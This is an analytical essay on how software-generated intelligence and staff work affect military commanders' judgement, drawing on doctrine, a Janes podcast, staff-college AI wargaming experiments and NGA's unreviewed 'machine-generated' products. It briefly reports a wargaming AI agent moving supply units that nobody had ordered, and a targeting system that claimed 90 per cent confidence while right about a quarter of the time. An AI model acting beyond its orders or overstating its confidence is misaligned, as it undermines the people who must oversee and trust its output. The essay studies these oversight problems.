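# Machine-Generated Analysis and Human Judgement in Military Decision-Making

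## What cognitive advantage means and how intelligence reaches a commander

Military commanders rarely see first-hand what they make decisions about. They depend on intelligence (assessed information about an enemy and the area of operations) and on a staff (officers who gather information, plan and coordinate for them). Software now does some of this work, including picking out vehicles in imagery, summarising reports and drafting plans. Its output is called machine-generated analysis, whether or not a person checks it before it reaches users.

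Armed forces that adopt such software tend to claim both that it will help their commanders understand and decide better than an opponent, an aim often called cognitive advantage, and that human judgement will stay central. These claims can conflict, because when software takes over a task, a person no longer forms a first-hand view by doing it. The public evidence on both claims is uneven. Most of it comes from American, British, NATO and Israeli sources, and much of the operational record is secret or rests on officials' own accounts.

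### From sensor to decision

*ADP 3-13, Information* (2023), the US Army's basic manual on the subject, uses an example to show how intelligence reaches a commander. An enemy platoon moves into an assault position. A company commander takes it for the lead element of the enemy's main attack. The battalion commander, who is one level up and has other reports from the area, takes it for a feint, a move that draws attention away from the real attack.

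The manual distinguishes four levels from observation to conclusion. Data is any signal or observation, such as a few minutes of drone video with shapes moving across it. Processing puts the data in context and yields information, for instance that four armoured vehicles were at a certain place at 18:40, heading west. Analysis refines this into knowledge: the vehicles form a platoon, the platoon could attack from its current position, and the rest of its company has not appeared. People then apply judgement to reach understanding. In this example, the battalion commander concludes that the real attack will come somewhere else. The Army follows joint doctrine in defining intelligence as the product of this work when the subject is a foreign nation, a hostile force or an area of operations. A report of four vehicles and an estimate of what the enemy intends therefore both count as intelligence,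 and a commander who receives them together needs to know which is which.

Scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research agency, doubt that the progression is so orderly. Their paper *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023) criticises a similar scheme to the Army's, the pyramid of data, information, knowledge and wisdom that UK defence often uses. It argues that most data about people has a context from the start, because somebody decided what to record. Crime figures, for example, leave out the crimes that police officers prevent with a quiet word, because this produces no record. Drone video is also incomplete, since a camera over a road records the vehicles on the road but not those under the trees. If this is right, part of the interpretation happens before any analyst or program receives the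 data, and further processing will not recover what was left out.

American joint doctrine divides intelligence work into stages, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists six: staffs plan and direct the effort, collect data, process it, analyse it and write up the results, pass these to users, and evaluate how well the whole process worked. All six run continuously and feed one another. The primer doesn't mention software in describing these stages. Military writers who do discuss software mostly describe what it can produce, and give few figures for how often that output is right.

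The path begins with a question. A commander with three drones cannot watch everything. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on intelligence practice, setting priorities is a key responsibility of the commander, the operations officer and the intelligence officer, because those priorities determine how a force divides its limited collection and processing capacity. In the example, the question might be where the enemy will attack tomorrow. Somebody has to ask that question before a program can schedule the flights to help answer it.

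Collection comes next. The US Air Force describes surveillance and reconnaissance as the main activities that feed data into the process, and notes in its doctrine that senior commanders often request them first. A drone can gather video for hours without anyone watching. People mostly supervise at this stage, with collection managers making sure the sensors gather data relevant to the question.

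The case for software is clearest in processing. Dstl's scientists think it would take millions of analysts to get through everything now available to them. A detection program can work through a day's video, mark the four vehicles and note their heading far faster than a person could. A person adds a check that the marked shapes are vehicles and not decoys, and some knowledge of how the footage was obtained and what it could not have captured.

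Analysis is more of a mix of machine and human work. Automated systems can search and collate reports, pick out trends and issue alerts, as the US Army observes, and a language model can turn the results into a readable paragraph. In its report on AI in strategic decision-making, CETaS (2024), a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, welcomes the wider range of material that AI gives analysts, but cautions that bias, robustness and the validation of sources are as much a problem for AI as for older sources of insight. The analyst mainly contributes rival explanations. Under joint doctrine, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, analysts should guard against deception by confirming earlier conclusions with several methods. For the platoon, this would mean checking whether radio traffic and supply movements fit a main attack. If one program has compiled all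 this evidence, the agreement may be worth less than it appears, because a single fault could affect all of it.

The intelligence officer then briefs the commander, perhaps for five minutes. Software can write the text and draw the map, while the officer can explain which statements rest on observation and which on inference, answer unexpected questions, and take responsibility for the assessment. A briefing can also easily leave out provenance, the record of where and when a piece of information originated and what anyone has done to it since. If "four vehicles, one camera, 18:40" becomes "an enemy platoon in an assault position", the commander cannot tell how little evidence supports the claim.

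The staff use the briefing to develop courses of action, the plans from which the commander will choose. They might propose moving the reserve to meet the platoon, or shelling the platoon and keeping the reserve where it is. Software can generate and compare many such options. In a foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (2025), edited by Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, the British historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman expects AI to help commanders by sorting out their options. He thinks it is best suited to missile defence, where a machine must compute a trajectory and find an interceptor in very little time. That problem is narrow and rich in information. He writes that many military problems are neither, and that they involve priorities among scarce resources and communications that may fail. When officers develop options, they can draw on knowledge that may not be in any database, such as how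 tired the reserve battalion is or what the commander is really trying to achieve.

The commander then makes the decision. Software that informs or recommends while a person holds the authority to decide is a decision-support system. Freedman believes machines can describe a route to victory but cannot settle what would count as victory, or what concessions would be worth making if it stayed out of reach. The battalion commander faces a smaller judgement of this kind in deciding how much to risk on the belief that the platoon is a feint. The intelligence staff then evaluate the decision by measuring its effect on the enemy, and the cycle continues with a new question.

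### Information advantage, decision advantage, cognitive advantage

The official terms for what commanders gain from intelligence have changed since 2000. That year, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for Intelligence Support to Joint Operations* treated the proper use of collection and analysis as essential for commanders to "gain and maintain information superiority". In November 2023 the US Army, citing changes in joint doctrine, replaced "information superiority" with "information advantage".

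The Army defines its new term, information advantage, in two ways in the same manual. The foreword describes an activity, "the use, protection, and exploitation of information" to achieve objectives more effectively than an enemy does. The second chapter describes a condition in which a force holds the initiative in situational understanding, decision making and the behaviour of relevant actors. The two definitions would need different tests, since a force can use its information well and still lose the initiative. The condition is also very broad, including public support at home and influence over foreign audiences. Only one of its forms, the force that "understands, decides, and acts more effectively than its opponent", is about what goes on in a headquarters. The Army adds that such advantages are relative to an opponent who is seeking the same thing and are often temporary, which is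 helpful for any version of the idea.

Decision advantage is a narrower term, which Dstl uses, along with the related term "situation awareness", to mean that the right information arrives early enough for people to make decisions that give them an advantage over an opponent. This definition is nearly circular, and Dstl's scientists concede that it can be hard to tell whether any of this is happening. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a January 2024 report from the London defence institute RUSI, names decision advantage as one aim of dividing military tasks between people and machines. In practice, the term mainly means reaching a sound decision before the opponent can respond.

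Cognitive advantage is the least settled of the three, and the Army manual's table of new terms does not include it. Forces that buy analysis software usually take it to mean that their own commanders will understand a situation better. Other writers use it mainly for attacking or defending how people think. A commentary in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, applies it to the Allied deception before the 1943 landings in Sicily, when a false story led Hitler to send forces elsewhere. NATO's recent work leans the same way. Its Chief Scientist issued a report on cognitive warfare in 2025. James Giordano, writing in INSS's *Research and Commentary* in January 2026, described the report's central point as the idea that the decisive terrain is often how people perceive, interpret, decide and act.

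The two senses are connected because the advantage is relative. A side can gain it by understanding more or by making its opponent understand less. The Army advises its commanders that every source an enemy uses, and every step by which the enemy's staff turn it into a decision, is an opportunity to interfere. An enemy could likewise interfere anywhere along the path from the drone to the battalion commander, including in the software. The Army acknowledges that data poisoning, which corrupts the data an automated system relies on, can impair the system.

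The most workable definition of cognitive advantage is understanding situations and making decisions about them better than an opponent does over time. Nobody can measure this directly, but people can test its parts.

Accuracy is the most obvious of these, and how well it can be tested depends on the question. Dstl's scientists distinguish puzzles, which have a checkable answer, from mysteries, which depend on human behaviour and may have no answer yet. The number of vehicles the drone filmed is a puzzle, while the enemy commander's intent is closer to a mystery because he may not have decided what to do.

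Speed is easier to measure, provided that the clock runs from the sighting to the moment when troops act, with all checking included.

Another part of cognitive advantage is knowing how sure one is, which statisticians call calibration. A well-calibrated intelligence officer who gives a probability of 70 per cent to each of a hundred judgements should be right about seventy times. The Brier score is a standard measure that combines calibration with accuracy. It is the average, over many judgements, of the squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An officer who gave 90 per cent to a main attack that proved to be a feint scores 0.81 for that judgement, while one who gave 60 per cent scores 0.36. Both thought the main attack more likely than not, but the first would have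 given the commander far more reason to commit the reserve.

To test adaptation to surprise, the examiner changes the situation to one that is new to both the software and the staff, and records how long they take to notice and how much worse their judgements become in the meantime. The test of endurance, the last part, is whether the other four hold up over months in which the enemy learns, people tire and networks fail. Freedman draws a comparison with satellite navigation in cars. Drivers came to trust it and stopped buying road maps, so when it fails in an unfamiliar place they are more helpless than before. In war, the enemy will be trying to cause such failures.

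Demonstrating an advantage is difficult even when its parts are separated. Dstl's scientists tried to run structured experiments on AI in intelligence analysis, measuring correctness, speed, stress and workload, and found them less useful than they had hoped. Few military personnel are free for controlled tests, so the samples may be too small for statistical significance. Also, no one usually knows what would have happened if a commander had decided differently. People can then easily mistake good results on one part, most often speed, for an overall advantage.

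### Speed and Boyd's loop

Much of the military enthusiasm for speed goes back to Colonel John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a theorist of decision-making. Boyd studied why US F-86 fighters did so well against MiGs of comparable performance, and broke a pilot's decision into a repeating cycle in which he observes, orients (makes sense of what he has seen), decides and acts. According to Timothy Grayson's chapter in the volume edited by Wright and colleagues, one of Boyd's early insights was that the F-86's larger canopy let its pilot observe more. A pilot who completes the cycle sooner changes the situation while his opponent is still reacting to the previous one, which officers call "getting inside" an enemy's loop.

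Grayson, a former special assistant to the Secretary of the Air Force who now works for the defence contractor Leidos, gives the plainest version of the view that Boyd's theory is about speed. He captions his diagram of the loop "The fastest OODA loop wins," but his argument is more careful. He thinks that forces which risk a great deal on each decision become afraid to decide, and so decide slowly. If commanders had more options and each mistake did less damage, he argues, they could decide quickly, learn from the result and converge on a better answer. He also warns that AI tools applied to a bad set of options will speed up decisions only slightly and may not improve the outcome.

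The value of deciding faster depends heavily on whether a mistake can be undone. When a commander sends one more drone to look at the platoon and finds nothing, the next pass through the loop easily corrects the error. But a reserve battalion that has set off towards a feint may take half a day to bring back, and a faster decision to commit it helps the enemy earlier.

Faster analysis may also save less time than it seems to. Dstl's scientists accept that AI can cut decision cycles from days or weeks to minutes, but expect staffs to lose some of that time working out why the system gave the answer it did. Suppose that a headquarters needs nineteen hours to respond to the platoon's movements: six to analyse them, one to decide and twelve to move the reserve. Software reduces the analysis to ten minutes, but the staff then spend two hours checking that the answer is sound. The total is now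 a little over fifteen hours, so the whole cycle is only about a fifth shorter even though the analysis is 36 times faster. A headquarters under pressure could save the two hours by not checking. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds wherever the slow part of an operation lies outside the analysis.

Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* that a decision based on a single snapshot may no longer fit the situation by the time anyone carries it out, while a commander who deliberately slows down to keep up with events may lose the chance to act. They conclude that advantage depends on keeping a headquarters' understanding in step with a changing environment as well as on completing the decision cycle fast. Their argument is conceptual and they offer no measurements, but it explains why neither "faster" nor "more careful" works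 as a general rule.

These disagreements converge on orienting, the second step in Boyd's loop. If orienting only means processing what the sensors deliver, better computing will shorten it. Murray and colleagues take a broader view. They draw on a 2011 extension of the loop that puts "disposition" before observation and "consequence" after action, on the grounds that biology, culture, institutions and past experience shape what people notice. The company commander and the battalion commander observed the same platoon but oriented differently, and orienting faster would not have told either of them who was right.

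Psychologists have a similar dispute. As Dstl's scientists recount it, Paul Meehl showed in 1954 that expert judgement went wrong more often than statistical prediction, and Richards Heuer of the CIA later promoted structured techniques to restrain analysts' intuition. Research on decisions under pressure is more favourable to intuition. In an emergency, firefighters and surgeons recognise a situation as resembling one they have met before, imagine an action and picture how it would turn out, rather than comparing a list of options. Dstl's scientists largely side with this second tradition for fast and messy situations, and note that the experiments unfavourable to experts mostly used problems with a known right answer. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that intuition does better on problems without a known answer, where nobody can measure how often it is right. Intuition can also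 be exploited, because an enemy planning a feint will try to make it resemble something the other side's experts have met before.

Software is now used in the disputed step as well. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that in current practice machines do the early work of observing and orienting and later carry out orders, with people in between. Within "orient", the line between processing data and interpreting it is hard to draw. A program that marks four vehicles has processed data, but one that labels them "main attack, 84 per cent" supports the company commander's interpretation, possibly before the battalion commander's other reports have arrived.

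### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, an automated process stops at a certain point and cannot go on until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the process continues within limits that people have set while someone watches and can intervene, so the action goes ahead if that person does nothing. The US Department of Defense's *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040* describes present military applications as mostly in the loop, and considers it highly likely that many important systems, including those for command and intelligence, will have moved substantially towards on-the-loop control by 2040. Murray and colleagues would like people to supervise most of the cycle in this way but keep direct control of the decision itself.

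Either phrase means little until someone specifies which step it refers to. A commander who must personally approve every strike is in the loop for strikes, but may have had no part in the detection, label or summary that produced the target. Those earlier steps may have involved no human at all.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. An officer makes the first error by passing on "main attack" because the screen displays it, and the second by never asking about the woods to the north because the software flagged nothing there. The second is harder to catch because there is no wrong statement to question. Experimenters have measured how strongly people rely on machine advice. The bias matters directly for in-the-loop control because a person who approves whatever arrives adds delay but little judgement.

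Rejecting good output is also a mistake. Dstl's scientists found that analysts trust a system less, and work more slowly with it, when they cannot tell how it reached an answer. They also describe expensive systems left unused in cupboards because nobody trusted them. A commander needs appropriate reliance from the staff, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. When a platoon is waiting to assault and the light is fading, the staff have to decide whether to rely on the output before they know if it is right.

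## The proposal to free the commander's mind from handling data

Mike Groen, a retired lieutenant general of the US Marine Corps, proposes that machines file, recall and layer reports so that the commander's mind can stay above this work, "on a pedestal", to anticipate and judge. He set out the idea in *Knowledge to understanding and how to get there*, a two-part podcast that the defence intelligence company Janes released in October 2025. Groen was director of intelligence for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and has since worked in AI consultancy. The host, Harry Kemsley, heads Janes' government and national security business. The third speaker, Sean Corbett, is a retired Royal Air Force intelligence officer who, according to Janes' *Fundamentals first*, chairs the company's strategic advisory board. All three wanted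 the idea to work, and they argued from experience, without measurements.

Groen argues that the brain cannot hold many layers of data at once, so sending a commander more reports may not improve the commander's understanding. He would also replace scheduled briefings, such as one at nine and an update at three, with a continuously updated picture. With enemy positions and ammunition stocks always in view, the commander could use the freed attention to plan ahead, setting an ambush where the enemy will probably go, working out where it will drive them, and setting another there. Groen calls this the "Jurassic Park School of Intelligence", after the hunter in the film who realises too late that the velociraptor is beside him. Speed matters to Groen, but much of the gain would come from looking two or three moves ahead.

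How much the commander should know about the machine is less clear. Groen imagines the commander asking whether there is enough ammunition, hearing yes, and moving on without needing to know how or why. Yet he also says he would not send a commander into the South China Sea without knowing exactly what the machine was doing "underneath the hood". The two statements are compatible if other people test the system beforehand and keep watching it, and Groen says that in war someone must have their fingertips on the machine all the time. That leaves the staff a good deal of work, and he doesn't estimate how much.

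### Three tanks and an argument

Groen's main example is his arguments with General James Mattis about reports in staff meetings, which involved no software. Groen was the intelligence officer of the 1st Marine Division under Mattis. He would say what he thought a report meant, and Mattis would answer that he had seen something that didn't fit. Groen says this is how a sighting of three enemy tanks became an estimate of a unit's condition. The tanks belonged to the first tank battalion, which had taken a hit the day before and so was probably low on ammunition.

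Software could have supplied much of this. A program can match the tanks to a battalion using a record of the enemy's units, and search the previous day's reports for what happened to it. It can do both faster than a tired officer, provided the records exist and somebody has connected them. A language model could also write that a battalion that was hit is low on ammunition, but that is an inference. A battalion under air attack may lose tanks without firing, and one that fought all day may resupply overnight. The estimate depends on which of these happened, and the argument gave Groen and Mattis a chance to ask.

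Groen thinks an AI cannot really judge that a source is weak and discount it the way an officer does. He is less categorical in the second Janes episode, where he says that algorithms can take account of a source's biases and past reliability. Both can be true, because a machine can keep a source's track record, while an officer may know why a source with a good record is likely to be wrong today.

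Mattis's side of the argument is harder to replace. He had observations that his intelligence officer lacked, he knew what he was planning to do, and he had the rank to reject a neat answer. If a program had told him "first tank battalion, probably low on ammunition", he would have had the same conclusion sooner, but he would not have learned which step in the reasoning was weakest. Groen credits the debate with raising the commander and the other decision-makers above the facts. His story therefore best supports a design in which software finds the battalion and the earlier strike, and the officers argue about the rest. It gives much less support to a design in which software delivers the finished estimate, although Groen also welcomes machines that suggest what the data mean. He does not say whether the tanks were actually short of ammunition.

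### Corbett's objections and Groen's replies

Corbett shares Groen's goal, but his biggest worry is whether the data are true. A system can lead a commander from one data point to the next without anyone having established that either is right. Groen answers that forces must test a system, know where its data came from and tune it to the place where they will use it, with experienced operators at the centre of the design. He also asks why anyone should trust the human alternative, an analyst he calls "Skippy" reading articles in an agency's basement. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, since people misread reports too, but Skippy's mistake starts in one report, while a fault in a shared system can reach every headquarters at once. The speakers leave deliberate disinformation for another day, although Corbett's objection is most serious there because an enemy will try to supply false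 data.

Corbett also doubts that a system can stand up to questioning. In 2016 he helped to brief Mattis at the Defense Intelligence Agency with an interactive display. Mattis asked what would happen if the parameters were changed, and the team could not answer until an analyst in the room did so from his or her own knowledge. Kemsley adds that an algorithm is a "black box", which Dstl's scientists also found to be an obstacle to trust among analysts. Software can now answer almost any "what if", so the 2016 failure is a poor guide to present systems, but it is still hard to tell whether the answer has any basis. Human experts have a similar problem. Corbett admits that he often knows what a news report means but finds it very hard to reconstruct his reasoning.

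Corbett describes spending a morning on a piece of analysis with 18 screens open, then putting the same question to an AI tool, which gave more or less the same result in about ten seconds. This is good evidence for Groen's view of the drudgery. Corbett could tell that the answer was sound because he had just done the work himself.

Corbett also fears that shared data will weaken mission command, under which a senior officer tells subordinates what to achieve and leaves them to decide how. If every level sees the same data, he argues, the people at the top will conclude that they know as much as the officer at the front and issue orders instead. As a targeting officer he had rules of engagement, a targeting directive and a lawyer beside him, yet he says he still had to refer 99 per cent of targets to senior levels in London. Kemsley remembers a general repeatedly telling an F-16 pilot over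 the former Yugoslavia to bomb a tank that the general could see but the pilot could not, although the pilot's rules required him to see it himself.

Other writers disagree about where this leads. The Defence Horizon Journal's *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* warns of micromanagement at the expense of mission command. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, from the US Army War College's press, is more hopeful that AI can reinforce mission command, but treats unequal information between levels of command as one of mission command's pillars. If that is right, a shared picture removes one of the reasons for leaving decisions to junior officers. Groen expects the shared picture to help a platoon commander work out why the boss gave an order and act accordingly, but he doesn't explain what would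 stop the boss from taking over.

Groen himself stresses one obstacle, "data tribalism", the habit among services and offices of keeping their data to themselves. An air force may withhold the output of a sensitive sensor, and an army may not want others to know the state of its equipment. Some of this secrecy is proper, but in his experience much of it comes from officials who are uncomfortable with sharing, and getting around them can take a month. When people plan in a room, the air officer can object that he needs three jets on the ramp, and the others can negotiate. A program that never received that constraint will produce a plan that looks complete but cannot work.

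Groen proposes building relationships before anyone needs them. Kemsley points out that until such trust exists, decisions will move up to the one level that can see everything. Corbett worried that decisions would also move up once everyone could see everything, so better data-sharing alone does not settle who decides. Commanders also need a rule about authority, and they need to follow it.

Kemsley asks how a force can decide faster than its enemy when wisdom and judgement take time to build, and concedes that the question may be impossible. Corbett replies that more information makes people want to take more decisions but does not necessarily make them wiser, and that even a force with the best information loses its advantage if it is not prepared to act. Groen says that people and machines each have a role and that users must learn the strengths and risks of the tools, perhaps starting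 at home, where he used a language model to plan an accent wall for his wife. This is sensible advice for people who already have judgement, but it does not explain how young officers will acquire it if machines sift the data from the start.

### Whether judgement needs the groundwork

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, are chiefly concerned with commanders' judgement. They use the term *coup d'œil* (literally "stroke of the eye"), which the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz applied to the ability to grasp quickly a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or reach only after long reflection. It lets a commander recognise the decisive point when reports are incomplete or contradictory. Clausewitz allowed for some innate talent, but Brittain-Hale and Soldaat emphasise that education, experience and repeated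 independent judgement develop the ability. If so, software that changes what officers practise will eventually affect the quality of their judgement.

On this view, Groen's proposal could work for his generation but fail for the next. He and Mattis could infer a battalion's condition from three tanks because they had spent decades with reports, maps and units. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* makes a similar argument about doctrine, the written principles that officers must interpret to fit a situation. Working out a decision from doctrine exercises a trained skill and makes the judgement the commander's own, whereas a language model can give a yes or no to someone who has worked through none of the reasoning.

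The argument is weakest in assuming that the groundwork trains judgement. An officer may learn very little from ten years of copying grid references onto a map, but probably learns a lot from arguing with Mattis about what they mean. If practice is useful because officers face many situations and learn how they turned out, a machine could take over the copying without harming the training. On the other hand, an officer sorting reports by hand sometimes notices the one that doesn't fit, and no one can predict when that will happen. Settling the question would require testing the tasks separately to see which ones officers can give up without judging worse.

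Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that AI weakens judgement through three mechanisms, of which automation bias has the most direct evidence. They cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. From a 2024 review, they conclude that the benefit of combining people with AI depends on active verification. But acceptance rates measure only how people respond to advice they are given. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also claim that habitual compliance erodes the ability to judge. To show that, researchers would need to follow officers for years and test them without the machine.

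They call the second mechanism algorithmic monoculture. Staffs that use similar models may all miss the same thing and lose the differences of view that help people recognise deception or surprise. The company and battalion commanders who disagreed about the enemy platoon might have agreed, wrongly, if one program had labelled it for both. The conditions for this are developing. According to Francisco Carneiro Júnior's *The Faceless War* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the US Army combined 75 contracts with the software company Palantir into one in July 2025, with a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. A common supplier makes shared errors possible, but it can also offer several models, and the contract does not show that commanders' judgement has narrowed.

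In the last mechanism, "delegated infopolitik", a system's design incorporates political and ethical choices that the commander no longer recognises as choices. A designer might set how much evidence a program needs before it lists a building as military. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes something close to this as "epistemic delegation", in which a private firm does not fire the weapon or authorise the strike, but its system has partly shaped the knowledge that made the strike look reasonable. This is more an argument about responsibility than a finding. Investigators could check it for a particular system by asking who set each threshold and whether the commander knew. Whether such choices also weaken a commander's *coup d'œil* is a separate and harder question.

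### What the staff college teaches

The US Army Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, prepares mid-career officers for staff work and larger commands. Two of its instructors, Edward Olson and John Yanikov, describe the teaching in Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025). Their principle is that students must understand their teams and the planning process before they use AI to speed up planning. They study joint and Army doctrine, history, leadership cases and force management, along with a "complexity toolkit" of data literacy, systems thinking, critical and creative thinking, and some basics of AI.

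The timetable does not follow the principle strictly, since instructors introduce military and commercial AI early in the year so that students can practise. Classes begin with how AI might help, go on to matching simple AI skills with particular planning steps, and end with students building their own tools for the larger exercises. Students therefore learn the fundamentals and the tools at the same time, and may start relying on a tool before mastering the work it does. Olson and Yanikov list what students built, including aids for threat assessment and medical planning, but give no results comparing these students' judgement with anyone else's.

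The college's best reply to the argument about practice is that machines can supply more of it. On 12 November 2025, 32 students in two groups used an AI agent in a wargame, in which planners play out a course of action turn by turn against an enemy's responses. Timothy Williams, Anthony Joyce and colleagues, including students who built the agent, report in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) that the groups completed nine turns in total in under three hours, while teams working by hand managed two at most. In the sixth turn, the agent found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students planning supply had missed. Groen wants machines to do this sort of tracking.

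The students also corrected the agent. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated the density of missile salvoes, and stopped it from moving supply units that nobody had ordered to move. Williams and colleagues conclude that the officers exercised judgement more often than in a manual wargame, where exhaustion and lack of time make the analysis superficial. This is plausible, but the agent returned 800 to 1,200 words a turn, which the group validated in huddles of only 60 to 90 seconds. Reading a thousand words takes about four minutes, so the group could test only a few points in each huddle.

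Some of the claims are weaker. Williams and colleagues say that students with AI identified 40 per cent more risks and branches (alternative paths a plan might take), but they don't explain how anyone counted them. Students who play more turns will also come across more risks, even if their judgement doesn't improve. The claim that repeated simulations inside each turn made nine turns worth 900 is mistaken, because an officer doesn't gain a hundred experiences when a model is run a hundred times on the same assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong, students who play more turns may learn the wrong lesson more thoroughly. They can guard against this only if they already know something about missiles and fuel.

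*US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), the college's own account, reports that students and faculty had two hours of basic AI instruction for the exercise, including how to override the agent. Captain Tyree Meadows, who led the work on the agent's prompts, told Hauck that AI "is not something you can simply offload thinking to." The students had apparently heard this warning, but it is unclear whether two hours of instruction is enough to make heeding it a habit under pressure.

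A later experiment at the college came closer to a comparison. In Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley report that 14 students with minimal AI support took about five hours to do a mission analysis, the early planning step that works out what a headquarters must do and with what resources. Two students with AI agents took two hours. Weist and Kepley rated the AI-assisted briefing 60 per cent equivalent to the other group's, or 90 per cent if they excluded slides that depended on maps and diagrams. They thought some of its text was clearer. These ratings are their own, and they measure how closely the briefing resembled the human one, which may not have been right. The AI version left out items such as risk assessments because the instructions had gaps.

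Weist and Kepley take the danger of skill atrophy seriously, but argue that good design frees staff from routine synthesis and can sharpen their skills in framing problems and making ethical judgements. The experiment could not test this because it compared two briefings and did not then give both groups a new problem without AI to see which had learned more about mission analysis.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) used surveys and usage rates to follow students at the Marine Corps' equivalent college who had access to a language model in four planning exercises. The students used it most in mission analysis and when working outside their own specialty. An artillery officer playing a logistics planner was much keener to use it than he would have been in his own field. That makes sense as a way to learn the basics, but it also means that students turned to the model where they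 were least able to catch its mistakes. They often asked one another instead of the model, which Chapa and Cantu see as a reason to build AI checkpoints into team planning. Groen's memories of Mattis suggest that such conversations were also worth protecting.

AI can also give students practice without doing their work for them. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes the Army college using language models to play the headquarters above the students in a final exercise, so the students still do the planning. Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, reports a proposal for military forces to train both with and without AI, including when networks have failed.

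Training without AI would also provide the missing measurement. A college could teach some groups with the tools and some without, then give all of them an unfamiliar problem with no AI and have examiners mark the answers without knowing which group wrote them. This comparison would be harder if every group used the tools, and Williams and colleagues want AI-enabled wargaming to be the default in every planning exercise at the Army's college from the 2026–27 academic year.

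## Intelligence products made without human hands at the US geospatial agency

The students at Fort Leavenworth could correct their wargaming agent because they saw its output before anyone acted on it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and makes maps and charts for the US government, now sends out some intelligence without this check. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced this at a conference in June 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, he said the agency had adopted a template to go around every such product, labelled "machine-generated GEOINT". GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, drawn from imagery and other data with a known location.

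Whitworth said the template marks a product as one that "has not been touched by human hands". He wanted combatant commanders, the secretary of defence and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions and understand the risk. Breaking Defense took him to mean that such products already circulate at the highest levels of government. Whitworth also suggested that none of the other 17 members of the US intelligence community routinely labelled its products this way.

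### What the label covers

The template includes a matrix that separates machine exploitation from machine dissemination. Exploitation is the intelligence term for examining an image and reporting what is in it, and dissemination means sending the result to its readers. They can fail in different ways. Software that exploits an image may mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher. When software only distributes the report, an analyst has made the identification, but the software may still drop a caveat or fail to send a later correction.

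The matrix also makes it less clear what Whitworth was describing. He called the products "100 percent machine-generated", which would not be true of a report that an analyst wrote and software sent. If only fully machine-made products carry the label, the matrix has little to distinguish. If mixed products carry it too, a reader has to check the matrix before drawing any conclusion from the heading. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that software generates the annotation from information in the product, but the agency would not release an image of the template or its full wording. Breaking Defense does not report how many products carry the label or what they are about.

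The subjects matter because Whitworth said in the same talk that in targeting, warning and safety of navigation, a model might need to be "humble enough" to accept a human double-check. He had explained the stakes in all three at a press breakfast the previous August (Defense Writers Group, 2024). Targeting depends on telling combatants from non-combatants, which he called one of the hardest things the agency does. Warning means establishing what is normal at a place and noticing a troubling change. Safety of navigation includes finding new obstacles near an airfield or an uncharted seamount in the path of a ship. At that breakfast he also used "targeting, warning and safety" to sum up the agency's leadership within the intelligence community. He said only that a human check "may" be necessary, and he did not explain who decides. If every product on these subjects needed one, there would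 not be much left for machines to send out alone.

A model cannot doubt its own output, so people have to build a check into the process. One way is to send a detection to an analyst whenever the model's confidence is low. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting system in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence, so this rule would have let its mistakes through without review. A rule based on the subject of the detection, such as having a person review every detection that could lead to a strike, would not depend on the model's confidence.

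### From labelled images to detections

Much of the agency's machine vision comes from NGA Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to apply AI to drone video and other imagery. The agency took over the project's geospatial work in January 2023. Many headquarters view NGA Maven's results alongside other data in the Maven Smart System, which is separate software.

The models first need thousands of example images in which people have marked and named the objects, work known as data labelling. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, puts the requirement at perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images for a single algorithm. Federal News Network's *NGA to launch 700M data labeling competition* (2024) reported the agency's plan to buy more of this work through a $700 million competition. For comparison, a news report that the agency quotes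 on its website estimated global spending on data labelling two years earlier at $800 million.

During training, software adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The agency then runs the model on new images to produce detections, a step called inference. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that this is harder than recognising a face at an airport gate. The traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the camera's view, while the object the agency is looking for may fill 0.02 per cent of a satellite image, and somebody is often trying to hide it.

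Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, spoke of millions of detections a day and 20,000 active users of NGA Maven. No staff could examine that many detections, which helps explain why the agency would let some output go out unchecked.

Analysts examine images after computer vision has detected objects in them. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, described the process at a conference in June 2026, MeriTalk reported. Computer vision also helps choose which images analysts open. The analyst then works out what the objects mean and records the findings as structured observations, in a fixed format that other people can search. The agency feeds these observations back into its AI systems, and Baker called the result a "virtuous data cycle".

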